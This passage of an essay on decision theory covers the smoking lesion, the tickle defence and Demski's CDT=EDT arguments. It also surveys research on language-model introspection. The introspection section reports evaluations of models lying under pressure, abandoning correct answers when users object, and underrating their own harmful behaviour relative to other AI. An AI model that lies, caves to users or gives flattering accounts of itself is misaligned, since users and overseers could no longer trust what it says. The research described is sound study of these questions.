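The third post keeps ratifiability and deals with two of its difficulties. The first is how to choose when several acts are ratifiable. Choosing the one with the highest expected value can bring back EDT's mistake. If Treutlein's smoke-lovers also assigned a value of −1,000 to being smoke-lovers, they would prefer to refrain, because refraining leaves them some hope that they are not smoke-lovers. Demski found no satisfactory general answer to this.

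The other difficulty is that sometimes no act is ratifiable. If an opponent is good at predicting which side of a penny you will show, learning that you will show heads is a reason to show tails. Demski therefore let agents choose a mixed strategy, which picks an act at random with chosen probabilities. In the penny game, showing heads or tails with equal probability is stable.

Demski then applied the same requirement to EDT. Suppose an EDT agent explores at random 1% of the time and knows its own policy, meaning what it does the rest of the time. Newcomb's predictor also knows the policy but cannot foresee when the agent will explore. If the policy is to take one box, box B is full even when the agent happens to take both. Taking both is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so the policy is not stable. If the policy is to take both boxes, box B is always empty, so taking both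 is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. The EDT agent therefore ends up taking both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

This is a tickle defence in which knowledge of the policy takes the place of the craving. Once the agent knows its policy, its act on a given occasion depends only on chance, so the act gives no further evidence about box B. The third post's full title, as listed in Demski's later sequence *CDT=EDT?*, is "Smoking Lesion Steelman III: Revenge of the Tickle Defense". This version requires less self-knowledge than Eells's. The agent needn't know what it wants or why it acts, only what it usually does, which it could learn from experience.

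The argument fails when a predictor can foresee the agent's exploration. Box B is then full whenever the agent takes one box, for whatever reason, so an EDT agent takes one box. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent still flees half the time when Death predicts perfectly, as though randomising might help, while an EDT agent recognises that it will die in either city.

Demski proposed a "Law of Logical Causality" for such cases. An agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act. A CDT agent that obeyed this law would treat a perfect prediction as something it controls and take one box. The lesion would still count as a cause, because an agent that knows its policy learns nothing about its act from learning of the lesion.

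Demski described the whole structure as "far from watertight". If the lesion worked by making the agent's hand slip after it had decided, news of the lesion would change the probability of smoking, and the law would imply that the lesion was an effect of smoking. That seems plainly wrong, and Armendt used slips of this kind as objections to Eells. A commenter raised the example of the consistency of the agent's own logic, which no act could affect. Demski agreed that the law would apparently imply that this consistency was also an effect of the agent's act, and that this seemed to get the agent into trouble.

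### When the two theories must agree

On 31 October Demski published a more formal version of the argument, and MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced it alongside the FDT paper. It represents a decision as a causal graph in which the agent's mixed strategy leads to its act, and it makes four assumptions:

1. Apart from exploration, each agent takes only acts that have the highest expected value according to its own theory.
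2. Every act has at least a small probability ε.
3. The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts.
4. Nothing except the mixed strategy influences which act the agent takes.

Under these assumptions, CDT and EDT allow exactly the same mixed strategies. Knowledge of the strategy screens off the act from everything further upstream, so the links between the act and its causes no longer carry any information. CDT cuts those links, but this doesn't change the result of its calculations. Demski also showed that with approximate self-knowledge the two theories' valuations are close, and that they get closer as the knowledge improves.

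The result depends on EDT comparing acts rather than mixed strategies. An EDT agent that compared strategies would regard "always take one box" as excellent news about box B. Demski replied that an agent who already knows its strategy gives every other strategy a probability of zero, so EDT cannot assign them a value. That is true, but an evidentialist who wants to take one box could reject the assumption that an agent knows its strategy before choosing it.

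Demski acknowledged that the fourth assumption is also demanding, since few agents could be sure that nothing in the world is correlated with their random choices. A later revision replaced random choice with the agent's uncertainty about itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects to play rock worries that her opponent expects it too, so she leans towards scissors. She then worries that her opponent expects scissors, and keeps changing her mind until she has to move. She therefore never becomes certain of her act, even though she doesn't choose at random.

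Demski concluded that an agent with much insight into itself will choose the same act whether it follows CDT or EDT, and that against realistic, imperfect predictors it will take both boxes. Demski did not like this result, but thought the remedy was updateless reasoning, bargaining or exploration that others can predict, rather than a better account of what an act would bring about.

### XOR blackmail again

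Within about two weeks Demski had found a problem that did not fit. *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017) considers an EDT agent that knows its own policy, explores by sometimes acting at random, and receives the letter from a perfect predictor that foresees even the random acts. Suppose the agent is a homeowner whose policy is to pay. On the rare occasions when she is going to refuse at random, the letter reaches her only if she has termites. Refusing still means that she has termites, so she keeps paying. Knowing her own policy doesn't help her, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintained.

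Demski's post covers only the perfect predictor, but the same method gives the opposite answer for one that knows the homeowner's policy and cannot foresee her exploration. There are two policies to check:

- If her policy is to pay, the letter arrives only when her house is sound. That holds even on the occasions when she refuses at random, so refusing costs her nothing and paying costs $1,000. She does better to refuse, and the policy is unstable.
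- If her policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when she has termites. Paying would then cost her $1,001,000 and refusing $1,000,000. She refuses, and the policy is stable.

An EDT agent who knows her policy therefore refuses to pay this predictor. The claim that self-knowledge never helps in XOR blackmail holds only if the predictor can foresee acts that the agent leaves to chance.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on the post that exploration has its own weakness, because an accidental act may have different consequences from a deliberate one. A partner who learns that you betrayed her through a random glitch may forgive you and go on cooperating. If all your betrayals have been glitches and you follow EDT, you will conclude that betrayal does you little harm. Demski agreed with the objection but still suspected that exploration reveals something important about how agents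 should reason about acts they don't take.

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski sets XOR blackmail apart as a special case, arguing that the predictor has to show a simulated agent a letter that the real one may never receive. An agent in this position should either choose its policy in advance or doubt what it sees. Demski concedes, as a "major caveat", that experience can correct an agent's expectations about acts it keeps taking, but not about acts it never takes. A CDT agent could keep refusing for ever and an EDT agent could keep paying, and neither would see its forecast fail.

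That gap eventually changed Demski's mind. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, which appeared by January 2019, observes that every argument that CDT and EDT agree had assumed that each act has some chance of occurring. Demski tests the assumption on a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, in which a perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that sees the large box full, and trusts what it sees, can be certain that it will not take both boxes, and no amount of exploration can make taking both possible. Demski now suggested that the agent should allow for the possibility that it is the predictor's simulation, much as Neal later proposed for the homeowner. In a note at the top of the post, Demski has since withdrawn support for that direction as well, but stands by most of the post's specific observations.

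## Can AI systems detect what drives their own choices?

Fallenstein's suggestion that an AI would know its own utility function suits a program that has the function written into its code. Today's AI agents mostly run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on text and then on examples and rewards. No line of code states what such a model values, so it may have only some of the following:

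- access to its own code and parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts
- knowledge of its goals
- a way of choosing that uses this knowledge in its probabilities

A network uses its parameters in every calculation but does not receive them as input. Even if somebody gave it the parameter file, it would face the same problem as its developers, who can rarely tell from the numbers what goals a model has. A model that describes its preferences correctly when asked might also still choose by a process that does not use that description. The tickle defence works only if the agent's knowledge of its preferences enters the calculation before it chooses.

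### Impulses and conclusions

A writer on LessWrong has proposed a way to reduce how much the agent must detect. If an agent reaches a conclusion using EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse, its acts may be correlated with whatever shapes its impulses. The writer holds that EDT should treat the agent as deciding only the conclusion, not the final act.

The smoking lesion can test whether an AI system detects what drives its own choices. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 10% of the time an impulse overrides a person's conclusion, making people with the lesion smoke and people without it refrain. If an EDT agent expects to conclude "refrain", only the lesion could make her smoke. If she expects to conclude "smoke", only the impulse of a person without the lesion could make her refrain. An EDT agent who compares acts will therefore refrain, because smoking is evidence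 of the lesion in both cases.

She gets a different answer if she compares the conclusions she could reach. Her probability of having the lesion is one half whichever she reaches. Concluding "smoke" raises her chance of smoking from 5% to 95%, which is worth $900, so she concludes that she should smoke. This deals with Armendt's slips without needing Eells and Sober's assumption that slips are random.

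The proposal fails if the lesion affects the reasoning itself. Suppose it makes the arguments for smoking seem slightly more persuasive, so that 60% of people with the lesion conclude "smoke" and only 40% of the others do. An agent who concludes "smoke" then has a 0.6 probability of having the lesion, compared with 0.4 if she concludes otherwise, and her probability of cancer is 0.196 higher. EDT counts this as a $196,000 loss against a $1,000 pleasure, so an EDT agent would refrain unless she could detect the bias in her own thinking. She therefore still has to detect whatever shapes her decision, though she can ignore impulses that arrive after it.

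### Reporting what drives a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a language model has a tickle. They fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100. The training examples included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

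The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used them to work out how heavily it was actually weighing each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been fine-tuned. Common sense about what people look for in a flat therefore does not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations.

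After the models were trained on correct reports for half the characters, the correlation between their reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half. The highest figure Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. But a correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for only about 56% of the variation in the actual weights, so the choices could still provide much more information about those weights.

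The models may also have given accurate reports without examining their preferences. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how training could produce a preference and, separately, a true belief about it. The same doubt applies to earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to seek or avoid risk and found that the models could describe these tendencies. The researchers said the match between the models' behaviour and their descriptions of it might reflect "two different effects of the same training data".

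If training produces both an AI system's preference and its belief about that preference, the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with training as the common cause. This is a bigger problem for claims about introspection than for the tickle defence, because screening off depends on what information the agent has, not how it got it. A belief instilled by training would serve as a tickle as long as it matched the preference. It would stop working if something later changed the preference but not the belief.

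Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a mismatch of this kind in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report internal signals such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another, the reports often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons late in the network. The models had relied on something that was only correlated with the neuron's activity. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers outside the training, and a single neuron's activity is much simpler than a goal.

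In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on characters' preferences with Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its new preferences accurately. Even that model learned to choose well before it learned to report accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had rewarded only choices. An agent can therefore act consistently on a preference that it cannot yet describe.

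To find out why, the researchers compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. Each model processes its input in 64 successive layers. In the accurate models, the newly trained parts that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered most for reporting were also in layer 38, but those for choosing were in layer 49. The preference may have entered the calculation too late for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. This is evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with choices inside the model, and therefore need not result from causal bypassing. The method separates groups of models but does not reliably classify a single one.

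Stating a rule and predicting one's own behaviour are also different abilities. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to leave five common ingredients, such as butter and garlic, out of its recipes. The share of dishes without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Asked to list the ingredients it would avoid, the model named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before training. But when asked what it would use in a particular dish, its answers correctly predicted whether it would leave out a given ingredient 87.8% of the time. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient overall would have been right 77.4% of the time.

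That model had some knowledge of its own habits but very little of its motives. Demski's version of the tickle defence requires knowledge of habits, and Eells's requires knowledge of motives.

### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues reported evidence that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that other models lack. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models trained on the same data did. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then describing it. An agent that did this would know what it was about to do, but not what caused the choice.

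Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models that had received no special training. They asked the models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

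More recent models do no better on a broader test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects.

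| What the model predicted from | Correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, using other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Such a theory cannot serve as a tickle in the smoking lesion problem, because agents with and without the lesion would hold it equally, so it cannot tell an agent which group it is in. The models also gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. An agent with this self-flattering bias would underestimate its chance of having a bad trait, so its own behaviour would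 still give it new evidence about that trait.

These correlations are much lower than those Plunkett and colleagues found, probably because the tasks were different. Plunkett and colleagues' models had just learned narrow preferences from thousands of examples, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about broad habits that nobody had taught the models to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, some predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

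### Noticing an unusual state

A smoker notices her craving without having to work out its cause. The nearest equivalent in a model might be detecting an unusual internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal calculations, then asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It also reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

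Later experiments suggest that models detect less than this implies. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two very large open models. The Qwen model detected up to 54% of injections, depending on where they injected the concept, but never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It apparently detected that something was unusual but often could not identify the injected concept.

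Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that the models they tested also had trouble identifying the source of a disturbance. In some trials, they injected nothing and instead told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported one in these trials too. Even when they could choose between "injection" and "prompt", they could not reliably tell the two apart.

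A model may need little self-knowledge to find a disturbance in its own internal activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting. But early in training, when the model was only guessing, a simple statistical classifier that read its internal activity already found the sentence 98.3% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, which may not be true of a goal.

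Models may be able to detect more than they usually report. When Macar, Yang and colleagues weakened one model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3% (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

The tickle defence requires an agent to know whether it has the particular cause in question, not just that something is unusual. An agent that often misses the cause also learns little from noticing nothing. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of having some hidden state, and would notice that state 20% of the time with no false alarms, then noticing nothing only lowers the chance to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. A disposition that came from training may not feel unusual to the model at all, since it has been there in every conversation.

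### How good a tickle would have to be

None of these experiments tests the smoking lesion, and none has a model report a hidden cause and then use that report in a choice where the cause matters. A hypothetical case can show what effect a partly reliable tickle would have.

Suppose a fault in training affects half of a batch of AI agents. It makes them more likely to take a harmless shortcut, which is worth $1,000 to any agent. It also raises their chance of failing badly later from 1% to 99%. Avoiding the failure is worth $1,000,000. Each agent has an internal reading that indicates whether it has the fault and is correct 90% of the time.

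One agent's reading says that it has the fault. Records of earlier agents with the same reading show that 60% of those with the fault took the shortcut, as did 40% of those without it. The agent calculates:

P(fault | reading, take) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.931

P(fault | reading, decline) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.857

Taking the shortcut raises the probability of the fault by 0.074 and the probability of failure by 0.072. EDT counts this as a loss of about $72,400, so the agent declines the shortcut. The same calculation for other levels of reliability gives:

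| How often the reading is right | Loss EDT assigns to the bad news | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | $196,000 | Decline |
| 75% | $148,500 | Decline |
| 90% | $72,400 | Decline |
| 99% | $8,100 | Decline |
| 99.9% | $800 | Take the shortcut |

The answer also depends on the stakes. With a reading that is right 90% of the time, EDT recommends the shortcut if avoiding the failure is worth less than about $13,800. A mediocre tickle may therefore be good enough for everyday choices but not for choices where the hidden cause could be disastrous.

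Even an inaccurate reading would be enough if the fault influenced the choice only through the reading, as the lesion works only through the craving in Eells's argument. EDT would then recommend the shortcut whether the reading was right 90% or 75% of the time. So it matters both how well a model can describe its preferences and whether those preferences affect its choices in ways that its description misses. Researchers could test the second by having models report their preferences before choosing, then checking whether choices still predicted the cause among models that gave the same report.

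### When training changes the decision theory

A hidden cause could also act through the agent's decision theory, though Eells thought a rational agent could ignore this possibility. Neal raises it for the smoking lesion and discusses the objection that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of it. CDT and EDT give these people the same advice, so the lesion must influence them through something other than their decision theory.

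That objection has less force for an AI, because developers can train it on exactly the problems where the theories disagree. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with the language model Kimi K2.6. In the training problems, the model and a copy of it each chose whether to cooperate or defect. Both did better if both cooperated than if both defected, but whatever one chose, the other did better by defecting. CDT therefore recommends defecting, while EDT recommends cooperating because a copy will probably make the same choice.

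The training compared each of Kimi's answers with its other answers to the same problem. Within each group, defecting always scored at least as well as cooperating, so the training favoured defection and the causal reasoning behind it. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

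The experiment measured what Kimi endorsed, but did not test whether Kimi could tell that training had changed its view. If Kimi could not tell, knowing all its desires would not help, because the hidden cause, its training, would have changed how it reasons from those desires.
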